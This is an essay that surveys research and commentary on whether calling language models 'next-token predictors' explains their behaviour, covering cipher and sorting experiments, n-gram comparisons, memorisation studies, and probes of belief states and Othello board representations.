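People who think "next-token predictor" understates modern AI systems mostly accept that the phrase is true. It correctly describes the pretraining task and the form of the output. But the network carries out a long computation between input and output, and the phrase would fit any computation that ends in token probabilities. GPT-J, the model that once preferred "turgeishity", was trained only on next-token prediction, so the phrase is as true of it as of any system in use. Yet nobody could have predicted that preference from the phrase.

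That is a modest claim about a description. Many people who make it also believe that the systems reason, understand or have something like a mind, but those beliefs need separate evidence.

### The redescription fallacy

People commit the redescription fallacy when they argue that models cannot have abilities such as reasoning because they learn to predict tokens and therefore do nothing else.

Millière and Buckner see two mistakes in describing these systems as next-token predictors. The description ignores post-training, which rewards things other than predicting the next token. It also confuses the objective a system was trained on with a complete description of what the system does. A student who takes chemistry only for the grade might learn chemistry or memorise past exam papers. Her aim doesn't show which she did, and a teacher who wants to know has to set new questions.

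People who make this case still accept some arguments based on how a model is built. Researchers can use complexity theory to prove that transformers of a given design cannot solve certain problems unless engineers change the design or the way they run the model. These proofs hold regardless of the training data.

They also concede to the sceptics that it isn't mysterious for a model to suggest plausible chess moves if its training data contain thousands of games, and that models memorise some passages word for word. But language models differ from the machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which holds a conversation by looking up replies in a giant database of every possible exchange. Language models can memorise only a limited amount, and they produce text that doesn't appear in their training data.

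A more careful sceptic holds that models do well on tasks close to their training examples and fail on tasks far from them. She can cite tests in which a superficial change of wording made a model's performance collapse. She doesn't commit the fallacy, because her claim is about what trained models do, and experiments could disprove it.

### A theorem that predicts little

A description can be exactly true and still explain almost nothing. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024), Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues proved that every language model with a fixed context window is equivalent to a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Markov used the same kind of process to model the sequence of letters in Pushkin's writing. In a language model, the whole text in the window counts as one state, and the model moves to a new state each time it adds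 a token, dropping the oldest one if the window is full.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 therefore give a chain with about 10 to the power of 4,699 states.

Zekri and colleagues illustrate the idea with a tiny network trained on a string of 0s and 1s. Each new digit depended on whether the three digits before it had an even or an odd sum. A window of up to three digits gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, so the table of probabilities fits on a page. Even here, the rule about even and odd sums explains more than the table, because it shows why 101 and 011 lead to the same next digit, while the table only lists both facts.

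For GPT-3, Zekri and colleagues put the number of non-zero entries in such a table at about 10⁹⁶³². The model was trained on 5 × 10¹¹ tokens, so its training text covered almost none of the table. The network fills in the rest by generalising from what it learned, and the theorem holds regardless of how it generalises.

The theorem would also hold for Shannon's human subject if he always guessed with the same probabilities when he saw the same 100 letters. He would then be a Markov chain with about 10^143 states. His knowledge of lamps and desks would help determine those probabilities, so calling him a Markov chain would not show that he lacked it.

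The equivalence has some uses. Zekri and colleagues derive limits on how badly a model can generalise, and show that if a model generates text indefinitely, the influence of its prompt gradually disappears. In their tiny network, this took about 300 steps at an ordinary temperature (a setting that controls how evenly the model spreads its probabilities) and about 30 at twice that temperature. These long-run results don't help predict whether a model will continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" or "are".

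### Explaining an ability away

Another way to argue from the phrase is to accept that a model behaves as if it had some ability, then give a less flattering cause for the behaviour. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine arguments of this kind. (Two of the four, Keeling and Street, work at Google, which sells language models.)

Some of these arguments are meant to show that the behaviour can be explained without the ability. One is that a model describes feelings because its training text is full of such descriptions, so we need not suppose that it has feelings. Another is that an apparent assertion is only a successful token prediction, so we need not suppose that the model believes it. Other arguments are meant to show that the ability is impossible. Examples are that a model cannot understand language because its training never involved working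 out what another speaker meant, and that it cannot feel pain because multiplying matrices does not involve a body.

An argument that an ability is unnecessary succeeds only if its debunking explanation rules out the ordinary one and is the better of the two.

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that a low-level description of a system often doesn't compete with a higher-level explanation of what it does. A neuroscientist can describe the nerve signals that moved a man's arm towards a glass without disproving that he reached for it because he was thirsty. Someone who says that a model "just multiplies matrices" must either accept the same reasoning about people or explain why it works only for machines. Saying that a model was trained to predict tokens doesn't clearly rule out a higher-level explanation either. Predicting the token after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, and predicting the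 one after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic problem. A model may fail to learn arithmetic or logic from such examples, but we can't conclude that it failed just because it was predicting tokens.

The debunking explanation is usually simpler because it leaves out mental states, but simplicity decides between two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the subject has to say where Sally will look. A model with a general grasp of what people believe should still pass when the names, objects and hiding places change, whereas some small changes should make a model fail if it only matches the story to familiar ones. Both results are compatible with the claim that the model predicts the next token.

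This is a good reply to people who use the phrase to rule out abilities, though it doesn't show that any model has them. A more informative explanation can also be wrong. Grzankowski and colleagues cite 2023 work by Tomer Ullman, who found that small changes to such stories made a language model fail, as the matching explanation predicted.

They accept that debunking may succeed for reports of feelings, since a system can draw on descriptions that people wrote to produce a convincing description of pain without being in pain. Arithmetic is different because some part of the system must work out the sums for it to keep giving correct answers for numbers it has never encountered.

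Showing that models can't have an ability requires identifying a condition for that ability and giving evidence that models don't meet it. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" claims that a language model has no model of the reader's mind, on the grounds that its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a network might learn to represent people's intentions because this helps it predict what they write or what human raters will prefer. This is only a possibility, but it shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from the training history alone.

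### The last word of a detective novel

The best-known popular argument for taking prediction seriously came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in a 2023 conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Sutskever gave the example of a long detective novel, with many characters and clues, in which the detective names the murderer on the last page. He argued that a model has to have understood the story to predict that name well.

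This argument is right that pretraining rewards working out who did it, as the loss formula shows. Suppose six characters are still suspects. A model that divides its probability equally among their names has a loss of log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, on the culprit's name. A model that has solved the case and gives the right name a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits.

But the reward is small, because a difference of 2.43 bits in a novel of 100,000 tokens averages about 0.00002 bits per token. The model can also get much of that reward in simpler ways. It might learn that the murderer in such books is rarely the obvious suspect, or have seen the name in a review. And some novels leave out the decisive clue, so no reader could have predicted the name with confidence.

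Sutskever's argument shows that a perfect predictor of fair detective novels would have to identify murderers somehow, but it doesn't show what an imperfect predictor has learned. Ordinary text contains a vast number of smaller problems of this kind, such as predicting the last line of a calculation or an offended friend's reply. Together, they give inference far more opportunity to improve predictions than the endings of novels do. Experiments that test whether a predictor tracks a hidden situation are better evidence than the thought experiment.

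### Jobs and levels

In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that "just a next-token predictor" confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy.

Alexander adds a level between evolution and thought. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and correcting itself when it is wrong. If so, people are also products of prediction. Alexander admits that the parallel with next-token prediction isn't exact, and neuroscientists still disagree about how much of the brain the theory explains. But his main point doesn't depend on the theory, because evolution alone shows that the pressure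 that shaped a system need not appear in its workings.

His most useful example is a finding from Anthropic about how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is literally next-token prediction, but that description omits how Claude does it. Claude has to compare the number of characters so far with the width of the line, though its input comes in tokens rather than characters. Anthropic's researchers reported that it represents such counts as positions along a curve that winds through six dimensions, and compares them by rotating one curve against another.

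The line-break result doesn't support Alexander's claim that, at the level of thought, both people and AI systems show "good, normal thinking". It shows that prediction can produce an elaborate mechanism, but it is no evidence that the mechanism resembles human thought. The evolutionary comparison isn't evidence of this either, since evolution also produced animals that don't think like people, such as jellyfish. Evolution and training still help explain what they produced. People's taste for sugar makes sense only in light of evolution, and Alexander accepts that a system's training history gives it particular strengths and weaknesses.

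### Before and after post-training

The journalist Kelsey Piper based her objection on post-training. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), she criticized Tyler Austin Harper's claim in *The Atlantic* that language models write by making informed guesses about which word is likely to follow another. She installed GPT-2, which has only been pretrained, and typed "who was the president in 1880". It continued with invented history about a president who resigned under fire. When she added "answer in iambic pentameter", it treated the instruction as part of a story and produced a passage about a Mrs. Taylor, whereas a current chatbot answers the question in verse.

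Piper concluded that "almost all of the intelligent behavior" of AI systems comes from the work done after pretraining. She compared today's chatbots with GPT-2, a 2019 model she says she chose because it would run on her laptop. That comparison can't support her conclusion, because today's chatbots differ from GPT-2 in size and training data as well as post-training. To measure what post-training contributes, one would have to compare a single modern model before and after it.

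One reader of The Argument replied that Harper was right, because post-training only shifts the distribution of predictions and almost all the information in the finished model was there already. He is right that the output is still a distribution over tokens. But any change in a model's behaviour, from more polite replies to correct proofs, is a shift in that distribution. The word "only" suggests that the change is small, but the output format doesn't limit its size.

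Piper also observed that a chatbot will write surprising text if a user asks for it, and asked how something that only produces the most likely token could do this. Her opponents can answer that surprising text is the likely continuation of a request for surprising text. This is correct, but it is useless as an explanation because it would work equally well for anything else the chatbot might have written in response.

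She said it would be more accurate to describe the systems as interpreting text and identifying the response that will win the most approval from their creators. This repeats the mistake she was attacking. One part of post-training does reward approval, but describing that reward explains the trained system no more completely than "next-token predictor" did.

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) takes a position between Piper's and her reader's. Lin counts "just next-token predictors" among the misconceptions but considers it partly true, because the model does predict the next token at each step. The mistake is to treat this as a full account of the deployed system, which may also have tools, stored documents and an agent's loop. Lin reports that giving GPT-4 search results improved its accuracy on FreshQA, a set of factual questions, by 32.6 to 49.0 percent, although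 the same network made the predictions with and without them.

Lin concludes that anyone who claims a model can do something should specify the tools and settings used. This is sensible, but those tools and settings are outside the network, so specifying them doesn't explain what happens inside GPT-4 when it reads a search result and picks out the relevant sentence.

### Seven meanings of "parrot"

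People who call a system a parrot may be making different claims. In *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Manheim separates seven claims and gives a verdict on each.

| What "stochastic parrot" may mean | Manheim's verdict |
|---|---|
| The model is a Markov chain over tokens | Dead |
| Its competence is brittle pattern-matching left behind by training | Ill or dead |
| It lacks the kind of internal process that reasoning requires | Ill or dead |
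| It cannot really revise its beliefs | Dead |
| It has no real goals | Ill |
| It cannot take responsibility for what it asserts | Caged and unkillable |
| It lacks some ingredient that no computation can supply | Unkillable |

The list is useful because evidence against one claim often has no bearing on another. If a model solves a new mathematical problem, that is evidence against the claim that it is brittle, but it doesn't show whether anyone can hold the model responsible for its assertions. That depends partly on how people decide to treat the model.

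Some of Manheim's verdicts are too quick. He writes that language models are not Markovian, but Zekri and colleagues proved that they are if a state is the whole context. He is right to reject the idea he goes on to describe, that a neural network works from a table of how often one word follows another. He also declares the claim about beliefs dead, citing models that use new information in a prompt and systems with external storage. A sceptic can reply that information in a prompt has no further effect once it leaves the context, because the network's weights stay the same. His list also has no separate entry for grounding, although the missing connection between words and things was the main point of the octopus story.

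### From "more than prediction" to minds

Bender and Inie worry about what people will say instead of "next-token predictor". They object to writing that someone "asked" a chatbot a question or that it "told" them something, because these words imply that the system understands communication and wants to take part. They also object to sentences like "ChatGPT helps the students", which treat the system as an agent and hide the people who built and use it. They recommend writing about what people use a system to do, and about what it is "good for" instead of what it is "good at".

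Their warning is reasonable, because words normally used for people can imply more than the evidence supports. A company can advertise "reasoning" to customers and, when a critic objects, reply that it means only that the model writes out intermediate steps. Similarly, someone can call a model "more than a next-token predictor" to make a point about hidden computation, then use the same phrase to make a claim about minds without new evidence.

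However, the recommended wording leaves out what a system is good at. A hospital considering software to read X-rays needs to know whether it will handle an unusual case, and saying that radiologists use the software to read X-rays doesn't answer that question. The hospital needs this information even if nobody should think of the software as a doctor.

Piper gives nearly the opposite advice. She writes that for almost any task on a computer, the best way to predict Claude's behaviour is to expect what a very smart and motivated person would do. This may often work, but Grzankowski and colleagues describe a failure. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon says of his injured son, "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models still gave this answer when users changed the story so that the mother had died in the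 crash. They compare this to a familiar human mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people answer "two", although it was Noah's Ark. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that people may be less prone to the models' error.

The token description does explain another well-known failure. Language models used to miscount the letter r in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and so has no direct access to its letters. This explanation depends on the units the model receives, so it would apply equally well to a system trained on a task other than prediction.

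Grzankowski and colleagues would allow some mental words if people define them thinly. In one such sense, a belief is an internal state that has a particular content and guides behaviour as beliefs do. A system could have one without being conscious. Lin similarly wants to keep words like "belief" for carefully specified functional roles. If "belief" is defined this way, the claim that a model believes Paris is in France is partly a claim about its internal activity. Researchers can look for a state that carries the information, change it, and see whether the model's answers about Paris change.

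## How much behaviour the statistics of text predict

The claim that a chatbot is a statistical model of text becomes testable once someone works out which mistakes we should expect if it is true. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) does this by reasoning about language models as biologists reason about animals. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and have to find them months later, so they should have a good memory for places. They do beat scrub jays, relatives that depend much less on buried seeds, on tests of spatial memory. Language models are pretrained to predict internet text, and this should likewise affect how they behave, even on tasks that have nothing to do with prediction.

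McCoy and colleagues expected a model to do better when the right answer is probable text, even if the task has only one right answer, so that probability should make no difference. They also expected it to do better on versions of a task that are common on the internet than on rare versions that are no more complicated.

### Why a probable answer should be easier

The argument for the first prediction uses the formula that IBM's speech group applied to garbled sentences. The most probable output for a given input is the one that makes this product largest:

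P(input | output) × P(output)

Rot-13 is a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". For a perfect decoder that receives "bjy", the first factor is zero for "own", so it doesn't matter how common either word is. A network that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives "own" a small value instead of zero. If the first factor is fifty times as large for "owl" as for "own", but the network makes "own" a thousand times as likely as "owl" at the end of the sentence "Are they now building a bridge of their", the product favours "own" by twenty to one. When McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 this sentence in rot-13 with "owl" at the end, it answered "own".

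The formula describes the problem that the network is trained to solve. They expected models to behave roughly as if solving it, but they don't claim that the network calculates the two factors.

### The cipher experiment

To test the prediction, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from Global Voices, a news site. They made a less probable set by replacing some words with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length. They made a third, very improbable set by shuffling the words within each of these altered sentences, leaving the first and last in place. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" In rot-13 all three look like gibberish, and a check with GPT-2 confirmed that the enciphered texts were about equally improbable. Any difference in accuracy would therefore have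 to come from how probable the answers were.

GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the ordinary sentences correctly and 13 percent of the shuffled ones.

Tokenization cannot explain this gap, although it helps explain why models miscounted the letters in "strawberry". The replacement words had the same number of tokens as the originals, and in a separate test GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9 percent of 1,000 single-token words.

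The wrong answers also fit the formula. When the cipher shifted letters by ten places, which is rare, GPT-4 sometimes replied with a motivational saying or the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. If a model has barely learned how a cipher relates input to output, the first factor carries little information, so the answer depends mostly on the second. But word frequency alone doesn't explain every error. In one message GPT-4 turned "decision" into "decryption", a much rarer word, apparently because the instructions were about ciphers.

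### Common and rare versions of a task

Every shift cipher uses the same procedure, so someone who can undo a shift of one place should be able to undo a shift of two. GPT-4 correctly decoded 82 percent of messages with a shift of one, 76 percent with a shift of three and 2 percent with a shift of two. On the web, people mostly use shifts of one, three (Julius Caesar's choice) and thirteen (which forums use to hide spoilers). GPT-4 scored at least 50 percent on each of these and below 3 percent on all the others. It was evidently not applying a general procedure for moving letters back by any number of places when it answered directly.

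Frequency doesn't explain the whole pattern. A shift of thirteen was by far the most common in the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched, but GPT-4 did better on shifts of one and three. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may contain a different mix of documents. OpenAI has not published that text, so outsiders can't check.

Sorting provides a better control. GPT-4 put 80 percent of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32 percent into reverse alphabetical order, which comes up about 150 times less often in web text. The difficulty of reversing an order is unlikely to explain this gap, because GPT-4 scored 82 percent when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80 percent in descending order, and those two orders come up about equally often in web text.

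*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the approach with another large contrast, this time in counting. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 percent of the time when there were 30, but only 17 percent of the time when there were 29, a number that is less common in text. The 97 percent probably overstates how well GPT-4 could count to 30, because a model that guesses a nearby round number will also be right when the answer is 30.

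The peer-reviewed version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, extended the tests to five models, including Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, and found the predicted effects of probability.

### A model trained to reason

These models had learned mostly from next-token prediction. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, ran some of the same tests on it. (Yao had moved to OpenAI by then, after completing the original project.)

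The probability of the answer still affected o1, whose accuracy on the cipher rose from 47 percent for the least probable sentences to 92 percent for the most probable. o1 no longer did much better on common versions of a task than on rare ones, but it got so many of both right that there was little room for a difference to show. McCoy and colleagues therefore made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", and o1 then did better in alphabetical order than in reverse.

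OpenAI hides o1's reasoning but reports how many tokens it contains, which gives a second measure of difficulty besides accuracy. o1 scored 100 percent at forming acronyms from the first letters of words, a common task, and 99.9 percent at forming them from the second letters, a rare one. However, it used far more tokens on the rare task.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that explaining a system requires considering every kind of training it received. That is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If reasoning training explains the successes and next-token training explains the failures, no overall score could count against the theory. Its predictions about which of two matched problems will be harder are still testable, and these are the ones the experiments support.

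GPT-4o made a similar error in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), which tested models on ciphers of this kind. It correctly decoded "muuj jkkjy hxotm pue", with a shift of six, as "good deeds bring joy". It then decoded the nonsense string "udnler coptzh", with a shift of three, as "ranker zlmqwe" instead of "rakibo zlmqwe". Its written reasoning was correct, but its final answer replaced a meaningless word with an English one.

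A single error by a 2024 model is weak evidence about the systems of 2026, which may decode such strings perfectly or run a short program to do it. A perfect score wouldn't refute McCoy and colleagues, because they claimed that some problems are harder for language models than others, not that the models cannot solve them. To test that claim on a stronger model, researchers would need to find problems hard enough for it to make mistakes or measure how long it works on each one.

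### How far counting goes

In these experiments, McCoy and colleagues measured the probability of sentences with GPT-2, which is itself a neural network. The claim that a model favours probable text is therefore weaker than the claim that it behaves like a table of word counts.

Timothy Nguyen tested something close to the stronger claim in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024). He trained small transformers on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia, then tried to match their predictions using counts from the same training text. Each rule used at most the last few tokens and could skip some of them. After "the tired old dog", one rule might count what follows "old dog", while another might count what follows "tired", any word, then "dog". For each context, Nguyen selected the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. That rule's most likely next token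 matched the transformer's in 79 percent of cases for the stories and 68 percent for Wikipedia.

These figures show that short-range counts can describe much of what a small transformer predicts, but not that counts could replace the transformer, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the prediction it had to match. Someone who had only the counts would need a way to choose the right rule in a new context, and making that choice may be most of what the network does.

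Agreement on the most likely token is also a lenient measure. Almost any method will continue "Once upon a" with "time". Two models may also agree on the top token but give it very different probabilities. If one gives "are" a probability of 0.9 after "The keys to the cabinet" and the other gives it 0.4, their losses on that token are 0.15 and 1.32 bits. Small disagreements also add up as a text gets longer. If two systems had a 79 percent chance of agreeing on each token, independently, they would agree on 20 tokens in a row less than 1 percent of the time.

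In *Infini-gram* (2024), Jiacheng Liu and colleagues removed the limit on the length of the sequence being matched. Their program finds the longest ending of the current text that occurs in a collection of up to 5 trillion tokens, then counts which tokens follow it there. A table of all such sequences would be too large to store, so they built a sorted index of positions in the collection and counted matches only when needed. The method correctly predicted 47 percent of the tokens in human-written text, and over 75 percent when the matching passage was at least 16 tokens long.

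The 47 percent measures agreement with what people wrote, while Nguyen's results measure agreement with a transformer's predictions, so the two aren't comparable. Still, 47 percent is impressive for a method that only looks things up. Combining these counts with the predictions of neural models, including some much larger than Nguyen's, improved those predictions, so the networks had not learned everything the counts contained. The method is weak when a user asks something new. If the longest match is the last four words of the question, the prediction ignores everything before them.

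Networks can also learn patterns that counting word sequences in their training text would not reveal. Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 experiment in which models were trained only on text where each verb was next to its subject. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects when many words came between them. Counting longer sequences would not have helped predict this, because the training text had no examples of separated subjects and verbs.

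### Learning answers and learning methods

A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model without a search tool can give the date reliably only if it appeared in the training data. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99 percent of the most frequently mentioned public figures they tested and 23 percent of the least mentioned. They suspect that models sometimes rely on memory for rule-governed tasks too, for example by memorising how particular words look in rot-13.

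In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues compared the two kinds of task in two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly its weights). They used a mathematical approximation to estimate how much each document in 2.5 billion tokens of the models' pretraining text had influenced a given answer, without retraining the models.

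Different documents influenced the model's responses to different factual questions, and the most influential ones often contained the answer. For simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line, the same documents tended to influence responses to many questions with different numbers. These documents rarely contained the answers, but many showed how to solve such problems with a formula or code.

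So the models' reasoning depended more on methods demonstrated in their training text than on answers stated there. The evidence is limited because the influence scores are estimates, the tasks were easy, and Ruis and colleagues examined only a small fraction of the pretraining text. Some answers may have been in documents they did not examine.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion about chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer. They trained small networks from scratch on strings of letters so that they could control exactly what the networks had seen. The tasks combined operations such as shifting letters along the alphabet and rotating the string, and the examples included the intermediate steps. The networks did perfectly on familiar combinations, but their accuracy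 fell to almost zero on unfamiliar ones, though they often still wrote plausible-looking steps. A little further training on the new combinations fixed the failures.

Zhao and colleagues took this as evidence that chains of thought imitate patterns from the training data and break down outside it. The experiment shows convincingly that a network can learn to write out steps without learning a general method, but it is much weaker evidence about commercial models. Training a network on only a few operations on letters is unlikely to teach it how operations combine in general, whereas large models are trained on programs, proofs and many kinds of puzzle. That o1 scores well on rare versions of tasks suggests that broader training helps. But nobody outside the companies can say exactly what is missing from a commercial model's training data, which is why Zhao and colleagues used small models.

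### What models memorise word for word

Language models reproduce some of their training text. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that GPT-J had memorised at least 1 percent of its training text. Memorisation increased with model size, the number of times a passage occurred and the length of the prompt. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book, although even the largest models they tested had not memorised most books.

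Large language models don't have room to store all their training text. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. They measured this partly by training small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so the figure may not carry over exactly to larger models. If it does, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained a Llama 3 model of that size on more than 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits for each token.

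Memorisation can therefore explain why a model recites a famous novel, but not why it writes a sensible reply to a new letter. Lin recommends checking whether an output is a near-verbatim copy. Lin also warns that publishers who look only for copied sentences may miss a more common problem, in which a model uses the structure of someone's argument without credit.

### Where the predictions run out

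One would also expect a system that learned from text to be sensitive to wording. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers. It got 46 percent right when the numbers were written in digits, 39 percent when they were in lowercase words and 17 percent when they were in words with alternating capitals, as in "tWo HuNdReD". The arithmetic was the same each time, but the text was progressively less like ordinary writing.

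The statistical account predicts the direction of such effects better than their size. It predicts that digits will be easier than alternating capitals, but not that GPT-4 will get 46 percent of the products right rather than 5 or 95 percent. No one derived from the next-token objective that o1 would do so well on rare tasks, either.

Some effects of wording have no obvious statistical explanation either. When McCoy and colleagues asked models to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, the models did better if the prompt mentioned that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. That makes sense, because people mostly write about the formula in connection with temperatures. But the models also did better when the prompt began with a sentence saying that they must return an answer based on an input, which added no information that McCoy and colleagues could see. They took this as further evidence that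 the models are sensitive to wording, but sensitivity alone doesn't predict that this sentence would help.

### People make related mistakes

People also make errors like these, even though logic and arithmetic don't depend on how familiar an answer sounds. Since people can reason, the errors don't show that the models don't.

People are more likely to accept an argument when they believe its conclusion, a bias psychologists call a content effect. For example, if no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, it follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe. The conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes is obviously true, but it does not follow from those premises. In experiments that Jonathan Evans and colleagues published in 1983, people accepted 56 percent of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and 71 percent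 of invalid arguments with believable ones. Ku and colleagues report that language models show the same bias.

Familiar settings help people too, much as mentioning Celsius helped GPT-4. Few people can work out which cards to turn over to check an abstract rule about letters and numbers. Most succeed when the same logic is presented as a rule that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age. GPT-4's "decryption" also has a rough human parallel, which Grzankowski and colleagues describe in another context. People who study a list containing "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" often confidently remember seeing "sleep", which was not on it.

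Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance on a particular occasion, so they don't conclude from such results that people cannot reason. Expectations can influence a person's answer even when the person has a method that would give the right one, and the same may be true of a language model.

When models and people make the same errors, that is not evidence that they reason the same way. A model might accept a bad argument with a believable conclusion because the people who wrote its training text did so. The effects may also differ in size. McCoy and colleagues gave their ciphers only to models, but they expect that people would be much better at ignoring probability when a task doesn't call for it. Someone who scores 82 percent with a shift of one place would hardly fall to 2 percent with a shift of two. If they are right about people, the contrast would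 support the conclusion that GPT-4 had not learned a general method for undoing shifts. It would not show that GPT-4 lacked methods for other tasks, or that later models lack one for this task.

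## Whether models trained on sequences learn the system behind them

Word counts take account only of what is in a text. Sometimes the best prediction depends on something that never appears in it.

Suppose a source repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Someone who starts listening at an unknown point hears a 0. It was either the fixed 0 or the random bit, and the fixed 0 is twice as likely, because the random bit is 0 only half the time. A 1 follows the fixed 0 and a 0 follows the random bit, so the next symbol is 1 with probability 2/3. If it is 0 instead, the listener knows where the source is in its cycle, because two 0s in a row can only be the random bit followed by the fixed 0. The symbol after them must then be 1.

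The listener has to keep track of a position that she never observes. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use this example to explain belief states, which are sets of probabilities over the hidden positions. ("Belief" means only those numbers here.) When a symbol x arrives, the listener updates her belief in each position j:

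new belief in j = Σᵢ (old belief in i) × P(x and move to j | i) ÷ P(x)

The sum runs over all positions i. Dividing by P(x), the probability she had given to x, makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

Belief states can differ even when they give the same prediction for the next symbol. After 01, the random bit comes next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after 10, because the listener can't tell whether the 0 was fixed or random. But the symbol after the next one is certain to be 0 if the listener has heard 01, and has only a one in four chance of being 0 if the listener has heard 10. A listener who treated the two cases alike would make worse predictions one step later.

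### Belief states in a transformer

To predict as well as possible, a network that carries a single state forward through a text has to preserve such differences. A transformer can look back at the whole text, so Shai and colleagues could only hypothesize that it would preserve them too.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a source with three hidden states that emits the letters A, B and C. A belief about the three states is a set of three probabilities that add up to 1, so each belief corresponds to a point in a triangle. The beliefs that follow from all possible strings form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers used linear regression to estimate the three probabilities from the 64 numbers in the transformer's last layer. The estimates reproduced the fractal, even for strings they had not used to fit the regression. When they shuffled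 which belief went with which string, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

Another source emitted two random bits and then a third bit that was 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. It had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next bit. The transformer's internal states preserved distinctions that made no difference to its next prediction. Distances between those internal states matched distances between the beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched differences in the next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

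These sources had three to five hidden states and at most three symbols, but nobody could list the belief states behind ordinary English. Shai and colleagues also note that they found the belief states but did not test how the transformer updates them.

### Carrying information and using it

The regression is an example of a probe, a simple model that researchers train to read specific information from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, a refrigerator's hum carries information about whether the compressor is running, but the refrigerator doesn't use the hum to operate.

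An internal state counts as a representation only if it carries information about something and the system uses it because it carries that information. Researchers test the second condition by intervening on the state and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers erased information about singular and plural from a language model's internal activity. The model then became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. This is evidence that the model uses a record of whether the subject is plural when it chooses "are" to follow "The keys to the cabinet".

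### An Othello board that the network never saw

Othello is a good game for such tests because the legal moves depend on a board that a list of moves does not show. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and all the trapped discs change colour. If a row reads black, white, white, empty, Black can play on the empty square, but that row would not make the move legal if the first disc were white. Discs often change colour several times in a game, so knowing who played on a square is not enough to know the colour of the disc there now.

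In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of tokens such as "A4", one for each square played. Nobody told it the rules or that there was a board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, against 93 percent for an untrained copy. To check whether it was recalling games, they trained another copy without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

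They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, was wrong about 20 percent of the time. A probe with an extra layer was wrong 1.7 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

The interventions are the strongest part of the experiment. Li and colleagues adjusted the network's internal activity until the probe read one square differently, then let the network predict the next move. If the edited board allowed ten moves, they compared the network's ten most probable moves with those ten and counted the mismatches. The network averaged 0.12 errors per case, against 2.68 if it had kept its original predictions. On boards that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06, against 2.59. The network can't have learned what to do on those boards by memorising games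 that contained them.

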